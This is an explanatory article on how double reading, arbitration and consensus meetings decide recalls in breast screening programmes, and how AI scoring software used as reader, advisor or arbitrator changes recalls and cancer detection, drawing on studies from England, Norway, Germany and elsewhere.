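# How AI input changes arbitration and consensus decisions in breast screening

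## How double reading settles disagreements, and where AI enters

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for regular breast X-rays, called mammograms, to find cancers before they cause a lump or another symptom. Women are invited every three years in England and every two in Norway and Ireland. Most mammograms look normal, and a few show an obvious cancer. Many show something ambiguous, such as a smooth round mass that may be a cyst, or a cluster of calcium specks. Someone has to decide which women to call back for further tests, which is known as recall. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer.

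In the United States, one radiologist commonly makes the screening decision. European guidelines recommend two readers for each examination, a practice called double reading. In England the readers are radiologists, breast clinicians and specially trained radiographers. Two readers will sometimes disagree, so a programme that uses double reading needs a procedure for settling disagreements. Artificial intelligence (AI), here meaning software that scores a mammogram for suspicion of cancer, can enter that procedure at several places. Its effect there depends a good deal on how people settle disagreements without it.

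### From two reads to a recall decision

The first reader looks at the images, compares them with earlier mammograms if the service has them, and records an opinion, flagging the examination if it seems suspicious enough to consider for recall. The second reader then does the same. If neither flags the examination, the woman returns to routine screening. If both flag it, many centres recall her without further discussion. If only one does, the examination is discordant, and somebody has to choose between the two opinions.

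How often the two readers disagree depends partly on whether the second can see the first's opinion. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, examined the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres, some of which hid the first opinion from the second reader. The readers disagreed on 3.57% of examinations when the second reader was blinded and 3.37% when not. The gap was wider among examinations that the first reader had flagged, at 38.6% against 33.0%. Second readers were more likely to agree with a flag if they could see it, and an examination with two flags may never reach arbitration. The centres that blinded their readers may have differed in other ways, since first readers there also flagged somewhat fewer women. An AI that receives only the images cannot be influenced by the first reader's opinion.

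Researchers judge this arrangement by a few measures. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose screening detects it. Researchers can't count missed cancers at the time of screening, so they wait and count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next round. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme correctly does not recall. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recalled women who prove to have cancer. Recalling more women usually raises sensitivity and lowers specificity and PPV.

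### Who decides, and about which examinations

Most of the procedures are called arbitration or consensus. In arbitration, a third reader or a panel decides on recall after the first two reads. In a consensus meeting, readers discuss the case together, usually with the original readers present. However, in *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus*, Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2017) reviewed 26 studies and found that researchers used the two terms interchangeably and sometimes combined them.

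In the trial from which Cooper and colleagues drew their data, 13 of the 46 English centres sent disagreements to a single third reader and 33 sent them to a group of two or more. In Guildford, a regular pair of experienced readers arbitrates on each weekday. From 2010 to 2014, the Irish programme held a meeting of three to five radiologists, some of whom might already have read the mammograms. In Norway, the two original readers confer first and call in a third person only if they cannot agree. If a Norwegian reader has given a score of 3 or more on the five-point scale of suspicion, the others cannot dismiss the examination without that reader's agreement. In one Dutch study reviewed by Hackney and colleagues, the two readers resolved 45% of disagreements by discussion. The other 55% went to a panel, which recalled the woman if even one member wanted to.

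These rules affect which women are recalled. A panel that needs only one vote to recall will recall more women than a panel that needs a majority, whatever the skill of its members. A reader with a veto can keep a flag that a third reader working alone might dismiss.

Programmes also differ in which examinations they send to arbitration. Some send only disagreements, while others send every flagged examination, including those that both readers flagged. The NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (updated in March 2024) lets each English service set its own policy, but strongly advises services with high recall rates to arbitrate all recalls until their rates come down. A unit in Gateshead switched to arbitrating all recalls. Morrell, Lowes and colleagues reported in the *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific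 meeting* (2024) that its recall rate fell from 7.1% to 4.6% among women attending for the first time and from 3.0% to 2.1% among the rest, with no fall in cancer detection. The national recall target also fell at about the same time, so they could not tell how much of the drop was due to the extra arbitration.

Whichever rule a service follows, the arbitrator sees only examinations that at least one reader has flagged, apart from a few that services send on because the woman reported a symptom. The NHS guidance therefore treats arbitration as a way to raise specificity that cannot add to the sensitivity of the two reads. At best, the arbitrator recalls every cancer that a reader flagged, and wrongly dismissing any of them lowers sensitivity.

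### What human arbitration achieves

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports figures for each step from the first read to the decision after arbitration, using a year of routine data on 805,206 women from 33 English centres. The first readers alone would have recalled 4.76% of the women. Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.19%, or 49,857 women. After arbitration the figure was 4.08%, or 32,863 women, so arbitration removed more recalls than the second readers had added.

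Without an arbitrator, a second reader raises the recall rate. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) found in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* that, in a Dutch series of 99,013 screens, the second radiologist raised the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6% and the number of cancers detected from 616 to 698.

In the English data, the screening round found 7,055 cancers, about 21 for every 100 women recalled. Only the second reader had flagged 627 of these, so each of those was a disagreement that ended in recall. On average they were smaller than the other cancers and more often confined to the milk ducts. Cooper and colleagues note that finding more such cancers may not be entirely beneficial, since some might never have caused harm.

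The 7,055 cannot include a cancer in any of the 16,994 women who had a flag and were not recalled, because such a cancer is found only later, as an interval cancer or at the next screening round. Nearly all the evidence on arbitration has this problem. The benefit of fewer recalls can be counted at once, but missed cancers take two or three years to appear. Only twelve of the 26 studies that Hackney and colleagues reviewed gave any information on interval cancers.

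*Screening-detected breast cancers* (Hofvind, Geller and colleagues, 2009) analysed 1,033,870 Norwegian screens, with every flagged examination going to consensus. The two readers disagreed on 5.3% of all screens, and both flagged a further 2.1%. The table combines the paper's counts with the numbers dismissed in each group, which Hackney and colleagues extracted from the same study. The recalls and the last column are calculated from these figures.

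| First two reads | Examinations at consensus | Dismissed | Recalled | Cancers detected | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag (discordant) | 54,447 | 36,380 | 18,067 | 1,326 | 7.3 |
| Two flags | 21,928 | 3,932 | 17,996 | 4,285 | 23.8 |
| All flagged | 76,375 | 40,312 | 36,063 | 5,611 | 15.6 |

The Norwegian programme's recall rate, the share of all screened women whom it recalls, was 3.5%. Its consensus recall rate, the share of examinations sent to consensus or arbitration that end in recall, was 47%. The consensus recall rate depends heavily on which examinations a programme sends there. If the Norwegian readers had discussed only their disagreements and decided them in the same way, the rate would have been 33%, although none of those women would have had a different result.

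The table also shows why disagreements are worth reviewing. A recall was about a third as likely to reveal cancer when only one reader had flagged the examination as when both had. Yet discordant examinations yielded 23.6% of all the cancers that screening detected, so a programme that dropped every disagreement would have halved its recalls but missed those cancers.

Interval cancers followed 117 of the 40,312 dismissals, a rate of 2.9 per 1,000, compared with roughly 1.7 per 1,000 for all other screens (calculated from Hofvind and colleagues' statement that the 117 were 6.5% of all interval cancers). Women dismissed at consensus were thus at higher risk than the rest, as expected given that a reader had flagged something in their images. Even so, more than 99% of them had no cancer diagnosed before the next round. The count does not show how many of the 117 tumours were at the flagged location,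 because the readers' first scores did not record where the finding was.

Nuala Healy and colleagues reviewed 187,333 screens at one Dublin centre and found that the two readers disagreed on only 1.3%, the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* Consensus meetings recalled 40% of the women they discussed and returned the rest to routine screening. The meetings covered 2,565 women and led to 108 cancer diagnoses, according to Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the ‘single-reader paradigm’*. Of 1,285 women who came back for a later screen, 12 had a cancer at the site originally in question.

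Different scoring scales probably explain the fourfold difference in agreement between Irish and Norwegian readers. A Norwegian score of 2, "probably benign", is enough to send an examination to consensus, while the Irish categories R1 and R2 both count as normal and a flag begins at R3. A lower threshold for flagging produces more disagreements, most of them easy to dismiss. Consensus recall rates from different programmes are therefore hardly comparable. Hackney and colleagues collected ranges of 27% to 50% after a third reader and 31% to 66% after a group decision, but these provide little evidence about which procedure is better. They found no study that had compared the accuracy of the two procedures on discordant examinations.

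The cleanest estimate of what arbitration misses comes from a part of the Dutch programme where radiologists recalled every woman whom either reader had flagged. Klompenhouwer and colleagues, whose study Hackney and colleagues summarise, later asked a third radiologist, who did not know the outcomes, to arbitrate the disagreements. All the women had already had further tests, so the researchers knew which of them had cancer. Where the second reader had been blind to the first opinion, arbitration would have cut the recall rate from 3.4% to 2.2% and raised the PPV from 22.3% to 31.2%. Sensitivity would have fallen from 83.2% to 76.0%, and the number of cancers detected from 7.5 to 6.8 per 1,000 screens. Only the fall in sensitivity was statistically significant, but both falls reflect the same missed cancers, so the detection rate alone does not show that arbitration is harmless. The third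 radiologist knew that the decisions would not affect the women's care, and may have been more or less cautious than in daily work.

### How much arbitrators differ

All these figures are averages over many arbitrators. In *Arbitration of round masses*, Wharton, Taylor and Cooke (2013) examined how much individual arbitrators differ. They had noticed that the weekday pairs at the Jarvis Breast Screening Centre in Guildford seemed to have different thresholds for round masses, a common and usually harmless finding. They picked 36 such cases from a month of arbitration, removed the identifying details, and gave all 36 to six pairs of arbitrators who normally worked together. Each pair included at least one reader with more than ten years' experience.

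The most lenient pair recalled 14 women (39% of the cases) and the strictest 29 (81%). The original arbitration had recalled 17. All six pairs agreed in only a third of the cases. They differed over what they saw in the images and over how much weight to give to the woman's age, the position of the mass or the presence of several masses. In a centre with a fixed pair for each weekday, a woman's recall could depend on the day her images were arbitrated.

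The audit is small, comes from a single centre and focuses on a type of finding chosen because arbitrators disagreed about it, so the spread across all discordant examinations is probably narrower. Wharton and colleagues also did not report which of the 36 women had cancer, so we cannot tell whether the lenient or the strict pairs were right. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with claims that AI has changed arbitration. If a hospital's consensus recall rate moves by five or ten percentage points after it introduces AI, a change in who attends the consensus meeting could have produced the same shift. Agreement with past human decisions is also a weak test of an AI, because another pair of arbitrators would have decided many of those cases differently.

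Group decisions also vary because one member may dominate or others may say what they think the rest want to hear. Hackney and colleagues cite a Finnish team that did not let its readers discuss discordant cases, so that no reader would overrule another.

### Three places for an AI

Most AI systems for mammography produce a score for each examination. To turn that score into an opinion, somebody must set an operating point, the score above which the examination counts as suspicious. This serves the same purpose as a human reader's choice between "probably benign" and R3. In a Norwegian study that AuntMinnie described in *Can AI and radiologists work in harmony for double reading?*, one system gave its top score of 10 to 745 of 957 cancers. If only a 10 counted as suspicious, the AI would not flag the other 212. A lower operating point would catch some of these but would also flag more healthy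 women.

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has a small round mass in her left breast. Reader A flags it, but Reader B thinks it is a cyst and does not. An AI scores the examination 7 out of 10, and the centre treats only scores of 8 or above as suspicious.

The AI may replace one of the two readers and so become a party to the disagreement. If it replaces B, only A flags the examination, which goes to a human arbitrator much as before. If it replaces A, nobody flags the examination and the woman returns to routine screening without arbitration. If the centre also counted a 7 as suspicious, A and the AI would both flag the mass, and under the narrow rule the centre would recall the woman at once. B and the AI would disagree, and the arbitrator would have to choose between a colleague who saw a cyst and the AI's score of 7. The operating point therefore determines which cases go to arbitration and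 which side the AI is on.

In another arrangement, the AI's output is given to whoever settles the disagreement. A and B read the mammogram and disagree, as they do today. The arbitrator or the meeting then sees the images with the AI's score of 7, and perhaps a mark around the mass. One arbitrator may consider 7 fairly high and recall the woman, while another may notice that it is below the centre's threshold and take it as support for dismissing her. The effect on decisions can't be calculated from the scores, so only studies of people making such decisions can measure it.

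The AI may also be the arbitrator. When readers A and B disagree, the software compares the woman's score of 7 with the recall threshold of 8 and returns her to routine screening, without a third person looking at her images. If the threshold were 7, she would be recalled. Because the outcome depends only on the score and the threshold, researchers can use stored mammograms to work out what an AI arbitrator would have decided, without involving patients. They still need follow-up over time to learn whether women whom human readers did not recall had cancer.

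The roles can occur together. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, an AI acted as a reader and the consensus discussion also reviewed its findings (Diagnostic Imaging, 2023). The AI's role matters a great deal for cancer detection, though. Like a human arbitrator, an AI that advises or replaces the arbitrator can help keep a cancer that reader A or B flagged from being dismissed, but it can do nothing about one that both missed. An AI that acts as a reader can flag such a cancer. It will also flag many examinations in which no person sees anything wrong, which tends to mean more arbitration, and the cancer among them is found only if the arbitrator agrees with the AI over the human reader.

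## AI as the arbitrator: scores tested against past human decisions

Researchers test an AI as arbitrator by applying a rule based on its scores to past examinations. They count the recalls the rule would have avoided and the cancers it would have missed. These counts are more reliable for women the readers recalled, because further tests showed whether they had cancer, than for women the readers did not recall.

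### Filtering recalls in Münster

In German screening, two physicians read each mammogram independently, and if either flags it, both discuss it with a third at a consensus meeting. These meetings cover up to a quarter of all examinations and dismiss most of the cases they discuss. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* (Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues, 2021) examined whether an AI could eliminate some of the recalls that remained after consensus.

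The researchers collected 2,257 examinations from 2011 to 2013 that had led the screening unit in Münster to recall the woman. The consensus meetings had picked out 2,584 lesions in these women. Further tests and two years of follow-up showed that 295 were malignant and 2,289 were benign. The women also had ten cancers that the meetings had not picked out, and the researchers counted these as misses for both the readers and the AI.

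The software was Transpara 1.5.0, a commercial product of ScreenPoint Medical, which employed some of the paper's authors. Transpara normally displays a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination. For this study, one of the screening readers located each recalled lesion on the images again and obtained the software's score for that spot, clicking on it if the software had not marked it. Displayed scores ran from 27 to 95, and a lesion without one counted as 0. A cutoff of 1 is therefore the most lenient possible, because it cancels a recall only if the software shows no score for any lesion that worried the readers.

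| Women | Malignant lesions recalled by readers | Malignant lesions kept by the AI | Women with no false-positive lesion, readers | Women with no false-positive lesion, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,257 | 295 of 305 (96.7%) | 278 of 305 (91.1%) | 11.1% | 38.0% |
| 900 with masses | 135 of 138 (97.8%) | 133 of 138 (96.4%) | 14.2% | 36.7% |
| 660 with calcifications | 154 of 157 (98.1%) | 144 of 157 (91.7%) | 21.2% | 34.8% |

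At this cutoff the AI would have prevented 592 of the 1,969 false-positive recalls (30.1%) and raised the PPV from 12.8% to 16.5%. It would also have dismissed 17 malignant lesions. One woman had a second malignant lesion that the AI kept, so cancer would have been missed in 16 women. Of the 17 lesions, 10 were invasive and 12 were calcifications. The readers had put 15 of the 17 in their lowest category of suspicion for recalled lesions.

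The AI would have cancelled 608 recalls, and 16 of those women had cancer, or 26 per 1,000. That is about a fifth of the rate among all recalled women, but more than four times the 6 per 1,000 that German screening finds among all attendees, so a radiologist could not safely ignore these women. Any higher cutoff would have missed more cancers.

The AI did much better on masses than on calcifications. It dropped only two of the 135 malignant masses that the readers had recalled, and it removed nearly as large a share of the false positives as in the whole group. With calcifications it dropped ten of 154 and avoided fewer false positives. Wharton and colleagues found that experienced arbitrators disagreed widely about masses, so a consistent second opinion might be useful there.

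One published case from Münster shows why the score has to be for the disputed lesion. The readers recalled a woman for a distortion in her right breast, which proved to be an invasive cancer. The software gave the distortion no score. It scored the whole examination 9 out of 10 because of some harmless calcifications, which the readers had not recalled her for. An arbitrator using the whole-examination score would have recalled her because of the calcifications, not the cancer.

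The study is seriously limited as a test of arbitration because it contains only women whom the consensus meeting had already recalled, so the AI could cancel recalls but never add one. A woman whose cancer the meeting dismissed is not in the data, even if the AI would have scored it at 90. The readers' 96.7% also leaves out every cancer in women who were not recalled, so it is not the sensitivity of the screening programme. Kerschke and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not test for an increase in cancer detection. They also did not separate lesions that one reader had flagged from those that both had flagged, and a tie-breaker would see only the first group.

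The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the AI, because the readers could consult earlier mammograms and this version of the software could not. In practice, a physician would probably weigh the score against other evidence rather than follow it automatically.

### Norwegian scenarios that change consensus and recall

Norwegian researchers also had data on dismissed women. In *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022) ran Transpara 1.7 on 122,969 examinations from 2009 to 2018. Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. The researchers then worked out what would have happened under 11 ways of combining the AI with radiologists. The table compares seven of them with what actually happened.

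| Arrangement | Examinations at consensus | Recalls | Cancers detected at screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists (actual practice) | 10,790 (8.8%) | 3,896 (3.2%) | 752 |
| One radiologist, and an AI that flags the top 5.8% | 12,724 (10.4%) | 3,357 (2.7%) | 721 |
| One radiologist, and an AI that flags every 10 | 17,394 (14.2%) | 3,412 (2.8%) | 729 |
| Two radiologists, reading only scores 6–10 | 7,955 (6.5%) | 3,201 (2.6%) | 735 |
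| Two radiologists, reading only score 10 | 2,805 (2.3%) | 1,437 (1.2%) | 653 |
| First radiologist reads all, second only scores 6–10 | 9,683 (7.9%) | 3,749 (3.1%) | 747 |
| First radiologist reads all, second only scores 8–10 | 8,880 (7.2%) | 3,614 (2.9%) | 746 |
| AI alone recalls the top 3.2% | None | 3,896 (3.2%) | 555 |

When the AI replaces a radiologist, the number of examinations at consensus rises by as much as 61%. Recalls appear to fall, but largely because Larsen and colleagues counted a recall only if the radiologists had actually recalled the woman. An examination that only the AI flagged therefore adds to the consensus workload but can never add a recall. In live screening, some of those women would be recalled, so the recall rates of 2.7% and 2.8% are probably too low.

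In counting cancers for these two arrangements, Larsen and colleagues also assumed that when the AI replaced the second radiologist and only the AI flagged a cancer, the consensus meeting would recall the woman if the original meeting had. This assumption affects 9% of the 729 cancers. If the meeting had sided with the remaining radiologist every time, the total would have been about 663.

The last row comes closest to letting the AI decide for everyone. With the same number of recalls, the AI found 555 of the 752 cancers. This comparison favours the radiologists, because the 752 are by definition cancers they found. The AI also recalled 44 women who were later diagnosed with interval cancer, and some of those cancers may have been detectable at the time. Even if all 44 were detectable, the AI's total would rise only to 599.

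### A tie-break rule at two cutoffs

Two of these arrangements can be read as tie-break rules. Suppose both radiologists read every examination, and the AI score is used only when the second radiologist flags one that the first did not. If the score is below 6, the AI dismisses the examination. If it is 6 or more, the consensus meeting decides as usual. The outcome is the same as if the second radiologist read only examinations scoring 6 to 10, because both rules remove only the flags that the second radiologist alone raised on examinations scoring below 6.

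Subtracting one scenario from another isolates the disagreements in which only the second radiologist flagged the examination. There were 3,761 of these. Consensus meetings recalled 679 of the women, and 89 cancers were found among them.

With a cutoff of 6, the AI would have dismissed 1,107 of the 3,761 examinations without discussion. The radiologists had recalled 147 of these women, five of whom had cancer. The rule would have avoided 142 false recalls and missed five cancers, or about 28 false recalls avoided per cancer missed. With a cutoff of 8, it would have dismissed 1,910 examinations, avoiding 276 false recalls and missing six cancers, or 46 per cancer missed.

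The higher cutoff would have avoided 134 more false recalls than the lower one and missed one more cancer, but cancer counts this small can easily mislead. A companion paper on the same examinations, *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation of 122 969 Mammography Examinations from a Population-based Screening Program* (2022), gives the AI scores of all 170 cancers that only one radiologist had flagged. Eleven scored below 6 and 18 below 8. Applying the rule to the first radiologist's lone flags as well would therefore have missed six more cancers at the lower cutoff and twelve more at the higher. The published counts do not show how many false recalls it would have avoided in that group.

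In the analysis so far, the AI can only dismiss women who score below the cutoff. A full arbitrator would also recall every woman at or above it, including those the consensus meeting decided not to recall. The next table compares both versions on the same 3,761 examinations, with all figures calculated from Larsen and colleagues' counts.

| Who decides | Recalls | Recalls with no cancer detected | Cancers detected |
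|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus meeting (actual practice) | 679 | 590 | 89 |
| AI dismisses below 6, meeting decides the rest | 532 | 448 | 84 |
| AI dismisses below 8, meeting decides the rest | 397 | 314 | 83 |
| AI alone, recalling 6 and above | 2,654 | 2,570 | 84 |
| AI alone, recalling 8 and above | 1,851 | 1,768 | 83 |

Letting the AI decide both whom to recall and whom to clear would have nearly tripled recalls at a cutoff of 8 and roughly quadrupled them at 6. It might also have caught some cancers that the meeting missed. Interval cancers followed 17 of the examinations scoring 6 or more and 16 of those scoring 8 or more, but in some of these cases the meeting had already recalled the woman and further tests had found nothing. The possible gain is small compared with more than a thousand extra recalls.

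Readers in Norway flag cases at a low threshold, so many flagged cases are easy to dismiss, but an AI that recalls by score alone would recall many of them. The two-way rule would probably increase recalls less in a programme where readers flag less readily. A cutoff of 10 would also limit recalls, but 45 of the 170 cancers that only one radiologist had flagged scored below 10.

### AI scores of cancers that readers disputed or dismissed

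Those 45 are part of a broader problem, which is that the AI was least reliable on the examinations for which a programme needs an arbitrator. Among the Norwegian cancers that both radiologists had flagged, 91% received the top score of 10, compared with 74% of those that only one had flagged. All five cancers with the lowest score, 1, had been flagged by only one radiologist. This is presumably because faint or unusual findings are hard for software as well as for people.

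The pattern also appeared with another commercial system, Lunit INSIGHT MMG. Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran it on about a million Norwegian examinations and reported the results in a conference poster. With the threshold set to flag a tenth of all examinations, the software identified almost 98% of the cancers that both radiologists had scored 3 or higher, and 91% of those that one radiologist had scored that high.

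Software can also give low scores to cancers that radiologists find suspicious. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, tested a third product, Vara. Of 5,977 cancers detected at screening, 107 were among the 70% of examinations that the software rated least suspicious. In 40 of these, one radiologist had given a score of 1 and the other a 2, the mildest kind of disagreement. In another 12, both radiologists had given a 3 or higher. Using the software to filter all recalls would have dropped those 12, but using it only to break ties would not have affected them, because the radiologists agreed.

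The two papers on the 122,969 examinations allow a rough estimate of how well a high score identifies dismissed women whom the consensus meeting should have recalled. The meetings dismissed about 1,370 examinations with a score of 10, and interval cancers followed about 17 of them, or 12 per 1,000. They dismissed about 3,380 with scores from 6 to 9, and interval cancers followed about eight, or 2.4 per 1,000. The risk was therefore about five times as high for dismissed women with a score of 10 as for those with scores from 6 to 9. But a programme that recalled every dismissed woman with a score of 10 would have had to recall about 80 for each interval cancer, assuming that further tests could have found it.

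Hovda and colleagues' larger sample contains more such cases. In 60 of the examinations that Vara rated among the 3% most suspicious, one radiologist had given a score of 1 and the other a score of 2, and an interval cancer followed. In 52 of these, the meeting had ended without a recall. An AI arbitrator set to recall that top 3% would have recalled all 52 women. The paper does not give the number of women without cancer whom such an arbitrator would also have recalled after a meeting had dismissed one radiologist's flag.

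A high score before an interval cancer does not always mean that the software had found the tumour. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* compared the software's marks with the site of the later diagnosis in 120 interval cancers that had scored 10. The marks matched the site in 93. Looking back, four radiologists judged that only 25 of these 93 cancers had been missed or had left a significant sign. The other matches may reflect changes too slight for a radiologist to act on. Estimates that treat every high-scoring interval cancer as preventable are therefore too high.

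However, these estimates leave out cancers found at the next screening round. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, another Norwegian study, women whom the meetings had dismissed had higher odds of these cancers too than women neither radiologist had flagged. An AI arbitrator might bring some of those diagnoses forward by two years.

### What a software update does to the rule

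All of these results come from particular versions of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 642 of the 737 cancers detected at screening. Version 2.1, which became available for clinical use in December 2024, gave that score to 689.

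The newer version also gave a score of 10 to more of the 3,071 women whom the radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, 963 instead of 774. If the AI had cancelled every recall with a score below 10, the old version would have avoided 2,297 false recalls but missed 95 cancers, while the new one would have avoided 2,108 and missed 48. If the AI had cancelled only recalls with scores below 6, the update would have reduced the avoided false recalls from 651 to 528 and the missed cancers from 17 to 4. A hospital using either cutoff could therefore have changed its recall policy unintentionally by installing the update.

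Most of the score changes among detected cancers were in the right direction. The AI score rose to 10 for 58 of them, including 23 that only one radiologist had flagged, and fell below 10 for 11 others. Both radiologists had given three of those 11 a score of 3 or higher. The number of interval cancers scoring 10 hardly changed, from 90 of 200 before the update to 89 after it. But 23 had risen to 10 and 24 had fallen below it, so an arbitrator using a cutoff of 10 would have treated almost a quarter of these women differently.

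The Münster study used a still older version, 1.5.0. Current software may miss fewer than the 17 lesions lost in that study, and the 30.1% figure may not apply to it either. The newer version would have to be run on the same lesions to show whether the trade-off between the two has improved or worsened.

### No sign of an AI tie-breaker in live screening

No study up to 2026 appears to have used AI to settle disagreements between two human readers in live screening. A systematic review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), found three broad uses of AI across 13 publications, none of which was arbitration. The AI served as a second reader, decided how many people should read an examination, or marked the images for human readers, who still made the decision.

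The wording of some live studies could suggest that AI was the arbitrator. One is the German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, since the third reader is the arbitrator in many programmes. In that study, however, the AI added examinations to the consensus meeting, where people decided on them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the British GEMINI study, in which a third human reader settled disagreements without seeing the AI's opinion. When the AI's result was recall and the human decision was against it, two or three senior readers reviewed the case.

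At least one press report has mistaken an AI second reader for an AI arbitrator. Warren, Venton and colleagues' *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), a large study in England's National Health Service, replaced the second reader with AI and left arbitration to human readers. In March 2026 the health technology site ICT&Health reported, under the headline *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study*, that the study had tested AI as the third reviewer who settles disagreements, and that the system had "performed comparably to human arbitrators".

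## Simulated arbitration between a human reader and an AI

If an AI replaces one of the two readers, a human must settle its disagreements with the remaining reader, but researchers who work with stored mammograms often have no such human decision to use. This problem does not arise when the AI acts as the arbitrator, because its score settles each disagreement.

When researchers put an AI in the second reader's place on past examinations, they have to assume how an arbitrator would have settled some of the cases, and their results depend heavily on what they assume. If neither original reader flagged an examination, the programme returned the woman to routine screening without arbitration. When the AI flags that examination, it becomes discordant, but nobody knows whether an arbitrator would have recalled her. The same gap appears when both readers flagged an examination and the centre recalled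 the woman without discussion, but the AI does not flag it.

### How the assumed recall rate drives the result

The number of women recalled in such a simulation has two parts:

recalls = women recalled by agreement + (discordant examinations × their consensus recall rate)

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women. The reader and the AI both flag 200 of them, and the programme recalls those women without arbitration. Only the reader or only the AI flags another 1,000.

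| Assumed consensus recall rate | Recalled by agreement | Recalled after arbitration | All recalls | Share of all women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 50 | 250 | 2.5% |
| 14% | 200 | 140 | 340 | 3.4% |
| 40% | 200 | 400 | 600 | 6.0% |

The highest assumption produces 2.4 times as many recalls as the lowest, with the same mammograms, reader and AI. All three rates are realistic. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, consensus discussions recalled 4.6% of examinations that only the AI flagged and 14.2% of those only one radiologist flagged, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* The Dublin meetings recalled 40%.

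A single recall rate also combines two kinds of disagreement that lead to recall at different rates. If the AI alone flagged 850 of the 1,000 discordant examinations and the reader alone flagged 150, the two Swedish rates would give about 39 recalls from the AI's flags and 21 from the reader's, or 6% overall. Lowering the AI's operating point would add mostly examinations flagged only by the AI, so the number of disagreements would rise while the share ending in recall would probably fall. A simulation that increases the number of disagreements but holds the recall rate constant would then overstate the extra recalls.

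The recall rate also combines the arbitrator's separate abilities to recall women with cancer and to dismiss women without it. If 10 of the 1,000 women have cancer, recalling all 10 instead of 5 adds only 5 recalls, while recalling 14% of the 990 healthy women instead of 5% adds 89. The total number of recalls is therefore almost no guide to how many cancers the arbitrator found.

### Letting the second reader stand in for the arbitrator

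The simplest way to simulate a missing arbitration decision is to reuse the opinion of the reader whom the AI replaced. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) did this with 275,900 mammograms from seven screening sites in the UK and Hungary. The AI was Mia 2.0, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, which employed several of the authors. It replaced the second reader. When it disagreed with the first reader, the study used the historical arbitration decision if one existed and the second reader's opinion if not.

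However, if there was no arbitration, the second reader had agreed with the first, so the AI is outvoted two to one. The table shows the possible outcomes at a site that arbitrates only disagreements.

| First reader | Replaced second reader | AI | What happened | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | No flag | Flag | No recall | No recall |
| Flag | Flag | No flag | Recall | Recall |
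| No flag | Flag | Flag | Arbitrator decided | Same decision |
| Flag | No flag | No flag | Arbitrator decided | Same decision |
| No flag | Flag | No flag | Arbitrator decided | No recall |
| Flag | No flag | Flag | Arbitrator decided | Recall |

In the first four rows the AI disagrees with the first reader, and the simulated result always matches the actual one. The two can differ only in the last two rows, where no arbitration takes place because the AI agrees with the first reader. The method can therefore show what happens when an AI agrees with the first reader, but not what happens when it disagrees. For example, a cancer that both readers missed is still missed in the simulation, even if the AI flags it.

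With the AI as second reader, the share of examinations needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, but the recall rate stayed at 3.8% in the UK and fell from 9.2% to 7.8% in Hungary. Cancer detection fell from 8.8 to 8.6 per 1,000 screens in the UK and from 7.7 to 7.6 in Hungary, within the 10% margin the researchers had set for calling the AI no worse. The AI flagged 111 of the 373 interval cancers, compared with 26 for the first readers, but only 27 of the 111 ended in a simulated recall. It also flagged 177 next-round cancers, of which 37 ended in a simulated recall.

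Sharma and colleagues regard their detection figures as a lower bound. This is reasonable because a real arbitrator would sometimes agree with the AI, but that also means their recall rates are too low. They suggest that a sensitive AI may reduce recalls, depending on how readers respond to it, although under their rule a lone AI flag could lead to a recall only if an arbitrator had already decided to recall the woman. The AI added disagreements on about 9% of all examinations. If nearly all of these were lone AI flags, recalling 5% of them would add about 0.45 percentage points to the recall rate, and recalling 14% would add about 1.3.

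### Drawing the missing decisions at random

Another approach is to simulate many possible arbitrators and see which would make the AI worthwhile. Marinovich, Lotter and Waddell did this in *Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation* (2024), a letter on 108,970 consecutive screens from Western Australia. Replacing one radiologist with an AI left 20,120 disagreements (18% of all screens) that no arbitrator had settled.

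The researchers gave each of these screens a random recall probability and repeated the draw 1,000 times. They moved the recall threshold to set the share of women the simulated arbitrator recalled in each of three groups. The first group had cancers that the programme had detected at screening. Since no arbitration had taken place, both radiologists had presumably flagged these cancers and the AI had not. The second group had interval cancers, most of which only the AI would have flagged. The third group had no cancer.

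An arbitrator who recalled every woman with cancer would have raised detection from the programme's actual 6.97 per 1,000 screens to 7.30, or about 36 more cancers across the cohort. Imperfect arbitration could easily erase this gain. To have a better than 95% chance of beating the programme's detection rate, the arbitrator had to recall all the screen-detected cancers and at least 63% of the interval cancers. An arbitrator who missed a fifth of the screen-detected cancers had to recall at least 91% of the interval cancers for the same chance.

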